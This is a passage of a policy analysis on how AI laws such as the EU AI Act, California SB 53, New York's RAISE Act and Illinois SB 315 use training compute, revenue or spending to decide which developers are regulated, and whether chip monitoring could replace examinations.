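*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than experimental. Ansari also finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no duties to inference.

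Goemans and colleagues call a second group of improvements "systems gain". Engineers surround a model with software, often called a scaffold, that gives it tools and memory or divides a task among several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A scaffold usually costs little compared with training, and anyone can copy the design once it is known. Other gains come from assets the developer never had, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

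All of these gains cause a compute trigger to miss developers it should catch, and counting inference compute too would not easily fix this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because a developer can trade training compute for inference compute. But users decide how much inference to use after the model is trained, and one customer may ask for a single answer while another pays for ten thousand attempts. A developer's total inference compute would largely reflect how popular its model was, and a trigger based on that total could miss one long hacking attempt among millions of short conversations.

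More promisingly, Goemans and colleagues propose testing what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. This is a better way to examine developers, but the regulator still needs another way to decide which ones to examine.

Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now "empirically false at the frontier". But Mertens and colleagues found that training compute accounted for most of the performance of the best models, although their data end in March 2025 and come from a test that leaves little room for tools or teams of agents. Goemans and colleagues add that extra inference did little for earlier models, which were too weak to benefit from it. Training compute therefore still matters a good deal, and a trigger is most likely to miss moderately strong models that someone is willing to spend heavily to run.

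### What goes into the count

Two developers that do exactly the same work can report different compute totals, because the main sets of counting rules differ. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned branches of training. They would also count paid queries to another company's model, and the developer would have to estimate the compute those queries used.

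The Frontier Model Forum would count only the end-to-end training run, leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations. The European Commission's guidelines count more, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but leave out failed experiments.

The table uses a hypothetical project to show how much this matters. It assumes that the Forum's rule excludes the generation of training data, which is the natural reading of "end-to-end training".

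| Activity | FLOP used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | 5 × 10^24 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | 8 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Tests done only for safety | 1 × 10^24 | Left out | Left out | Left out |
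| Total | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave this developer unexamined under the Forum's method but not under the other two methods. If the developer had also used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its own teacher model, its total under Casper and colleagues' rule would rise to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues object that a narrow count gives developers a reason to move work into whatever the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. They say that V3 relied heavily on distillation from R1, a stronger DeepSeek model, and that the reported figure left out the cost of training R1. The Forum represents large AI companies, which would have fewer duties under a narrower count.

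A broad count tends to produce false alarms, whereas a narrow one tends to miss developers that should be examined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs make up a minority of companies' spending on research compute. Counting all the related experiments could therefore more than double a developer's total, even though a failed run leaves nothing in the finished model. The broad count is still safer for a trigger, because a developer under examination can explain its failed runs to the regulator.

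Casper and colleagues make an exception to their own rule for open models and data that a developer obtained free from others. The developer would not count the compute behind them, because the figures are often impossible to find. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months, to stop a company from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as free.

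The other exception covers work done purely to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't penalise safety testing. Developers might stretch this exception, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors could check. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, because a company can replace machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute, with human-written data, which takes none but costs more.

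The exemption for open resources leaves a large gap because a developer can start from a powerful open model and add a small amount of training, typically less than 1% of the original compute according to Ansari. Casper and colleagues mention that California's vetoed SB 1047 had a secondary threshold for developers who build on a model that is already covered, but make no recommendation of their own.

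### Hooker's objection

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to write into law. In passages that Ansari quotes, Hooker calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of Cohere at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised the case for policymakers. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in which models the rules cover.

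The argument has two main steps. First, compute does not determine capability, because data quality, later fine-tuning and new designs also change what a model can do. Second, capability does not determine risk, which also depends on the training data, the safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. Cohere accepts thresholds in other fields, such as those for low birth weight or for the risk that aircraft will hit obstacles near airports, where it argues that good evidence links the measurement directly to the harm.

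Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, not training compute. Its primer notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. The efficiency estimates published since then support Hooker's argument better because they compare models by compute.

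The primer also criticized the thresholds in July 2024 because existing models were unlikely to meet them, so the rules would overlook present risks. Less than two years later, Bertuzzi reported the opposite problem. A threshold that had caught almost nobody was now catching dozens, which illustrates the instability Hooker described.

Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that regulators should look at a model's training data and intended use, since a small system in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one confined to a laboratory. But they accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny of data and use. So they disagree with Heim and Koessler mostly about how important compute should be, and about everyday harms that Heim and Koessler would leave to other laws anyway.

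### Moving the line

One reply to Hooker is that a law can include a way to change its threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers provide for updating the number or replacing the measure. Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three or six months.

The EU's experience is less encouraging. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its criteria up to date with technology. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reports that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

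Supporters of updating the threshold also disagree about which direction it should move. Transformer calls for it to rise slowly, so that only a handful of the largest companies have to comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead holds ability fixed and calculates that a model which took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024 if g is 3. It concludes that monitoring must cover more compute over time or begin with a wide scope. *The Closing Window* likewise says that a threshold's success depends on models below it remaining harmless.

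A single compute threshold cannot both keep pace with the largest training runs and screen for a fixed set of abilities. Suppose a regulator raises a threshold of 10^25 FLOP fivefold a year to match the largest runs. After two years it stands at 2.5 × 10^26. If g is 3, meaning the compute needed for given abilities falls threefold a year, a model with the abilities that first took 10^25 can now be trained with 1.1 × 10^24, which is 225 times less than the new threshold. The higher threshold spares the regulator many false alarms, but it no longer screens for those abilities.

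Heim and Koessler see more promise in "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the base year would count as 9 × 10^25. A threshold in these units could stay the same while methods improved. But the regulator would need a figure for the yearly gain, and current estimates run from almost no progress to a factor of 200. An industry average would also be wrong for many individual models, because Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency within companies. To correct for those differences, the regulator would have to measure what each model can do.

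### Adding other tests, or keeping compute

Heim and Koessler call it "misguided" to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because a regulator can use both. A capability test can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, and a user count can catch a modest model that has spread widely. The AI Act already allows this, since a model can qualify through its capabilities or by a Commission decision. Caputo doubts that these routes will be used much. The EU's AI Office has few staff and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so the Act's compute threshold will probably decide most cases.

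The strongest defense of compute triggers is that the alternatives come too late, because they require a model to test or users to count. Under the EU guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training starts (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), accept that compute is imprecise but still defend it as a way to pre-select models for evaluation.

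This answers Hooker's objection for the leading developers, because compute still accounts for most of the performance of the best models and a regulator gains a great deal from knowing about those models early. The objection remains unanswered for developers a year or two behind. Covering companies by size would catch some of them, but not a small company with an efficient model.

By examining the leaders, the regulator can at least learn what to look for next. If examiners find a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the central estimates of g imply that another developer could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP nine months to two years later. The regulator would have that long to find another way to detect such a model or to prepare for its release, though distillation or heavy use of inference could shorten the time.

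## Laws that use compute to choose whom to regulate, and the case for company size

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use training compute to determine which AI developers have extra duties. Under all four, the developer calculates its own compute, and no outside body monitors its chips to confirm the figure. The three American laws also take account of a company's revenue. Some critics would go further and regulate developers based on how much they spend, rather than on the compute used for any one model.

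### The triggers and the duties

The EU sets the lowest threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. The American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and do not explicitly give officials this power.

The first of the three laws, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

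Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who report dangers. A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures the parameters of unreleased models, and manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

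New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amending bill in the New York State Assembly (2026) replaced the text with California's definitions, almost word for word, and put a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge. It also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

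Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Law and status | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks the compute figure |
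|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines possible since August 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The developer estimates it; the Commission can demand information |
| California SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Model reports, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published framework and summaries of internal risk assessments | The developer alone |
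| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement every two years | The developer; the state office can ask for more information |
| Illinois SB 315 (takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028) | Same as California | Similar to New York, with a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | The developer; the required audit does not extend to the definitions |

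The state laws may not last in their current form. IAPP reports that a White House order seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nevertheless describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Who checks the count

European officials can ask how a developer reached its compute figure, but SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power. It does not require developers to register training runs, and the report that accompanies a new model need not state how much compute went into it. A company that wrongly puts its total at 9 × 10^25 would publish nothing, so it would look the same as a company with no frontier model. The Attorney General can sue for violations, but would first need a reason to suspect one. An employee might provide that reason,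 since the act preserves existing protections for employees who report violations of it.

Audits in Illinois won't close this gap. Only a company that already accepts that it is a large frontier developer will hire an auditor, so the audits cannot find a company that has left itself out. The statute requires the auditor to judge whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and reports, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models". The compute threshold is in a different section, among the definitions, though an auditor might still look at compute when deciding which of a company's models the framework has to cover.

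New York and Illinois also forbid large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly requires the statement to identify the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and people the state can contact. It does not require a compute figure, although the state agency can ask for more information. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* also lets the state office decide what information to require. Either agency could therefore ask for a compute figure and the method used to calculate it. But the developer would supply the figure itself, and a company that believed or pretended that it was below the threshold would not file a statement. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 a year, which is less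 than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large".

California's legislators seem to have recognized the problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider how easily someone other than the developer could verify that a company is covered, and whether a company can know this before it starts training. These are two of the advantages Heim and Koessler claim for compute. But the legislature would have to pass any change.

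*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the system for years. It also calls for California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. On compute, SB 53 currently relies much more on trust than on verification. This matters because an error in the compute count can keep a company out of the process altogether, while verification might catch an error in a risk assessment.

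In an early account of workshops on regulating advanced AI, Toner and Fist suggested requiring cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks on customers using very large amounts of compute, which could help officials identify models that developers ought to report. They wanted the requirements to be light because heavy ones might drive developers to spread training over scattered or less advanced chips that are harder to monitor. None of the four laws requires cloud companies to run such checks.

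The revoked US order of 2023, Executive Order 14110, also relied on developers' own reports, above a line of 10^26 operations.

### A federal process without published criteria

The US government now chooses models very differently. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which he used to direct a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to draw up a framework for reviewing AI models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep this framework secret and that, as of August, the process had been running for eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines.

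Participation is voluntary, because an executive order can create new obligations only if a statute already provides the power. But the government has other ways to persuade companies. During those eight weeks, it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because they would lose more by resisting.

De Mooy accepts that the government should keep some of its tests classified, and objects mainly to the secrecy about which models it will test. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. Export controls offer a precedent. For decades the government published the key length above which its rules applied to encryption products, but kept secret how it assessed those products. Officials could likewise publish a compute threshold or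 a list of worrying abilities for AI. De Mooy regards compute as a way to screen models, not as a definition of risk, and would combine it with capability tests, checks for significant changes after training, and attention to how widely people use a model.

If the criteria are secret, a company cannot design a model to fall just below them, as it could with a threshold written in a statute. Officials who look at abilities could also select an efficient model that used little compute, but they would first have to learn that it exists, and a voluntary process doesn't guarantee that. Secret criteria also leave outsiders unable to tell whether the government treats similar companies alike, whereas a developer that disagrees about a compute threshold can show its arithmetic.

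A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would return to a threshold of 10^26 operations and add independent audits. Sexton would prefer a federal definition that accounts for capabilities and that officials could update, because only the federal government can set a single national standard.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on advanced AI should cover large developers and not particular models. They call this entity-based regulation, and the argument has four steps:

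1. A threshold based on a model's properties soon stops picking out the models that matter.
2. Many serious risks come from how a company operates, not from any one model.
3. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and officials can follow their spending more easily.
4. The law should therefore cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, exceeds a set amount.

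The first evidence that model thresholds age quickly comes from the time of SB 1047, California's earlier bill, which also set its threshold at 10^26. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, and a much smaller model, o1-mini. The small model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

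They also expect "training compute" to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator has to decide whether the compute that serves those customers counts as training. A company might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Someone would have to decide whether the new model is covered because its predecessor was, and whether it matters that human researchers helped. The definition in the three state laws includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't answer these questions.

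Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that states would count compute differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not in another. That has not happened so far, because New York and Illinois copied California's definition. It could still happen if the three states' agencies interpret the definition differently or their legislatures update it at different times.

Legislators might respond by dropping compute as the criterion and covering any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring it under the law. This is a serious problem while the public depends on developers to run most of the tests. It would matter less if officials ran the tests themselves, or if developers had to run them regardless of what they found, as in Heim and Koessler's two-stage design.

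The claim about ageing is more convincing for models behind the frontier than for the leading companies' models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the strongest models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. For those years, they object that too many other models will exceed it too, so officials with little technical expertise will have to spread their attention thinly. Sexton cites Epoch AI projections of 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. But that figure overstates the burden of laws such as SB 53, because one company can train many of the models and needs only one framework for all of them.

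### Risks that belong to the company

The second step of the argument is about what regulators should examine. Suppose a company finds a much more efficient way to train models but guards the method badly. A foreign government could steal it and train powerful models, even though none of the company's own models had caused harm. A company might also fail to vet its staff and let a saboteur into its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent this.

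Other risks arise when a company combines its models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, whose training excluded dangerous biological data. The developer also has a much weaker model trained on some of that data. Neither model is especially dangerous alone, but together they could be. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also do more than one large model, even if each small model used too little compute to pass a threshold.

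Ball and Ramakrishnan compare bank regulation with drug regulation. Regulators can approve each drug because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because a safe banking product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a developer keeps changing, connecting and defending its models after release. The comparison fits models that a company runs on its own servers, but it fits less well once a company has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, because the company then no longer controls how people use or alter the model.

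Covering the company would also remove the need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and lets large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models and systems, and on how it had looked for them. It would report major decisions between these reports.

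These are good reasons to examine a company's practices as a whole. They are less relevant to how a regulator should choose the company, since a law could select it by the compute used for one model and then examine everything it does. The argument for a spending trigger therefore depends mostly on whether spending is a better way to choose companies than compute.

### A line drawn in dollars

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an example, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop the most advanced systems, so a high threshold would spare startups and let officials concentrate on a few developers.

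Spending is also hard to define. Under the sample wording, research counts if it aims at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. A large technology company would have to separate its spending on this research from its spending on other work, including research on narrower systems, and divide the cost of chips that train models on some days and serve customers on others. These disputes resemble the ones about what counts as training compute, but accountants are used to dividing costs between activities, and legislators without technical training would find the arguments easier to follow.

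A dollar threshold also becomes outdated. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion would pay for about 14 such runs. If the price of compute halves in two years, the same sum would pay for about 28. A company could then train a model well beyond California's compute threshold, pay for many experiments, and still spend less than $1 billion. Meanwhile, the largest developers' spending may grow and bring more companies over the dollar threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that legislators will have to adjust an entity-based trigger, but much less often than a model-based one.

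A developer might also split its research among several companies so that none spent enough to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking rules, for instance, treat companies under common control together, and labour law has a test for whether separate firms are really one enterprise. With so few companies at the frontier, such an attempt would be easy to notice. The three state laws take a similar precaution by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

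### A model that opens the whole company to examination

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid law that a single model triggers but that applies to the whole company. Any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, or had spent at least $100 million on the compute to train one, would face rules covering all of its risky activities. If a company had one model above the threshold and nine below it, officials could examine all ten, rather than just the one that a purely model-based law would cover, and could also ask how the company secures its research methods and vets its staff.

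A version of the hybrid could cover only developers that have both a large model and high yearly spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such laws would keep some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds but could be a "sensible, intermediate step". California enacted SB 53 less than three months after they published this. The law is close to that version but uses revenue instead of spending.

However, SB 53 covers company practice only in part. It requires a framework describing the company's internal governance and its own use of its models, but the framework applies only to the developer's frontier models. The security requirement covers the parameters of unreleased models and does not mention research methods. In the example of the capable agent and the weaker model with biological data, the framework would cover the danger only through the agent. The act's whistleblower rules are broader,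 protecting safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold.

### Four developers under the different rules

Four invented developers show where the triggers give different results. The first, a rich company with modest models, has revenues of $20 billion and spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI, but its largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is a new laboratory that has no revenue, spends $2 billion of its investors' money a year, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The third is a small firm that has spent $40 million in a year and trained an efficient but dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The fourth, backed by a foreign government, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on chips the government supplied free, and reports revenues of $100 million and spending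 of $400 million. The table assumes that regulators know the true compute figures and that each law can reach each developer.

| Developer | EU AI Act | Three state laws | Spending above $1 billion | Hybrid (one model above 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company, modest models | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| New laboratory without revenue | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered | Covered |
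| Small firm, efficient dangerous model | Only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| State-backed developer | Covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered | Covered |

Whether anyone should examine the rich company depends on what it does with its money. If it is developing valuable training methods or running hundreds of small models together, Ball and Ramakrishnan's concerns apply in full. If it is making modest products for its customers, examining it would be a false alarm that wastes some of the examiners' time, but light reporting duties would be a small burden for a company this size.

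The new laboratory shows a weakness in using revenue. It has one of the largest models in the world, but in California it would not have to publish a framework, and in Illinois it would not need an audit either. Its remaining duties would also be hard to enforce, because both states' civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. Even if it earned $2 billion in a year, it would not count as large until the following year. A trigger based on spending would have covered it from the start, because it spends money long before it earns revenue.

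The small firm escapes nearly all of this regulation. The European Commission could designate its model, but would first have to learn what the model can do. California's legislators acknowledge in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if dangerous abilities spread widely, covering the largest companies may not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. They suggest spending heavily on making essential services harder to attack. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models might also become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

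This result follows partly from what legislators mean by "frontier". Toner and Fist distinguish models at the leading edge, where nobody yet knows what to expect, from models above a fixed level of risk. The leading edge moves, while the second group keeps growing as older abilities become cheaper to build. Toner and Fist prefer to regulate the leading edge, mainly so that governments can anticipate new developments. A spending trigger suits this aim well, but it is poorly suited to stopping a known danger from spreading. As the cost of training a dangerous model falls each year, companies of any size will eventually produce one.

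Compute is a better measure than company size for a state-backed developer. Free chips and electricity might never appear in its accounts, but outsiders can roughly estimate its compute from satellite images and chip sales. That estimate would not give California or Illinois any practical power over a company with no business there. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company-based law would also need to decide how to treat developers that work for the US government.

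### How defenders of compute thresholds reply

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that a large training run shows that a company has built, or is about to build, something powerful, which a large budget does not. Compute is also a better guide to when to look, because developers know the size of a major run in advance, whereas a yearly spending figure wouldn't show which month mattered. Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme partly addresses this by requiring developers to disclose major decisions as they make them, although the official would then rely on the company to recognise which decisions are major.

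Defenders such as Toner and Fist also value compute because it is fairly easy to verify. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used but not how much the customer paid its researchers. The four laws make little use of this advantage because they currently rely on developers' own figures. Under that approach, reported compute is no easier to verify than reported research spending, and it may be harder, since accountants already audit many companies' spending.

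Developers could manipulate both kinds of trigger. Toner and Fist mention the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could try to split training runs or research budgets in the same way. Pistillo and Villalobos reply that legislators should close the loopholes in a compute threshold and keep the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend spending thresholds similarly, pointing to rules that treat related companies as one. The risk of evasion is therefore not a clear reason to prefer either trigger.

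The two positions also differ less than their labels suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has devised a better model-based measure than compute, and they leave room for triggers that combine the two approaches. Heim and Koessler support adding other measures to compute. How a law combines the measures affects which developers it covers. Suppose that eight developers exceed a compute threshold, nine exceed a spending threshold, and seven exceed both. A law that requires both would cover seven developers, and one that requires either would cover ten.

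The state laws impose their fuller duties only on developers that have both a large model and high revenue, so a developer that falls below either threshold avoids them. This makes sense if the main concern is burdening small companies. If the purpose is to find developers worth examining, it makes more sense to cover those that meet either threshold, because an examiner can stop examining a company that proves harmless but cannot examine one the law leaves out. Such a rule would cover new laboratories, rich companies and state-backed developers and require a few more examinations, but it would still miss small firms with efficient models.

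## The argument for monitoring compute instead of examining developers

When a law covers more developers, officials have to carry out more examinations, and few people are qualified to do them. One response is to stop examining developers and monitor their chips instead. The strongest argument for this is that powerful models are multiplying faster than a regulator can hire experts, while the factories that make advanced chips and the sites that can house tens of thousands of them remain few. Officials can count chips without reading a company's research or deciding whether its tests were good enough. A developer would also find it harder to pass off 40,000 chips as 4,000 than to choose tests that suit it. On this view, a small agency protects the public better by monitoring every large use of compute than by examining a handful of developers thoroughly and never reaching the rest.

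### How many models there are to examine

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the counts for both thresholds.

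| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33 (counted) | Up to 55 | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | Over 200 | 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

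Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent. They probably understate the totals, since the database leaves out many less prominent models. Epoch AI also counts a model and the later versions trained from it as one, so a regulator that treated each version separately would have more models to examine.

The growth in models is better established than the growth in developers, which neither forecast covers. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from only 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. An agency with 20 examiners, working in teams of four and taking three months over each examination, could complete 20 examinations a year. Epoch AI's central forecast implies at least 170 new models above 10^26 FLOP in the three years to the start of 2030, or about 57 a year, so an agency that examined every model would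 fall further behind each year. If it examined each of 12 companies once a year, it would have capacity for eight more examinations.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle the larger number of models or raise their thresholds. In its central scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would therefore keep the workload manageable, but it would miss models that reproduced older abilities at lower cost.

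### What the argument assumes

A shortage of examiners is a reason to want a substitute for examination, but compute monitoring would be an adequate one only if four premises hold. Dangerous abilities must require large amounts of compute. That compute must be somewhere it can be monitored. The people monitoring it must be able to tell what its users are doing with it. That information must be enough to keep the risk acceptable. If any of these premises is false, a dangerous model could get past the monitoring, with no examiner to catch it.

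### Whether dangerous abilities need large compute

This premise is roughly true of the newest abilities, because training compute still accounts for most of the performance of the best models. It becomes less true of each ability as more efficient methods reduce the compute needed to reach it.

It also assumes that no dangerous model has been trained yet. Someone who steals a finished model, or downloads a published one, needs only enough chips to run it. For this reason, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference and post-training. If dangerous systems already exist, they write, governments would have to concentrate on inference, and controls on training would matter less. Large amounts of compute therefore remain necessary only while developers keep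 their strongest models secure. Officials cannot check that security by counting chips, so they would have to examine the developers.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider ways to stop the required compute from falling. Governments could ban lines of research that make training more efficient, monitor AI researchers' computers, and track where key researchers are and whom they work for. These measures might keep compute monitoring effective for longer, but they would be far more intrusive than asking a company for its test results. A regulator that relied on them would therefore lose one of the main advantages of counting chips.

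### Whether the compute is in places that someone can watch

The best-supported part of the case is that compute is physically concentrated. A 2023 article in Asterisk, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, puts the number of factories able to make advanced AI chips at fewer than two dozen. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is hard to remove. The article proposes a registry of each chip's owner, updated at every sale, like the registers governments keep for cars. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments would face no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres.

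By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of what was in operation, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest served many purposes, including smaller developers' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. Monitoring compute therefore means monitoring a large amount of ordinary business to find a few training runs.

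A list of chip owners would not be enough either. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The deal changed which developer used the chips but not who owned them, so a registry of owners would not have recorded it. A regulator would also need the rental agreements or the provider's customer records.

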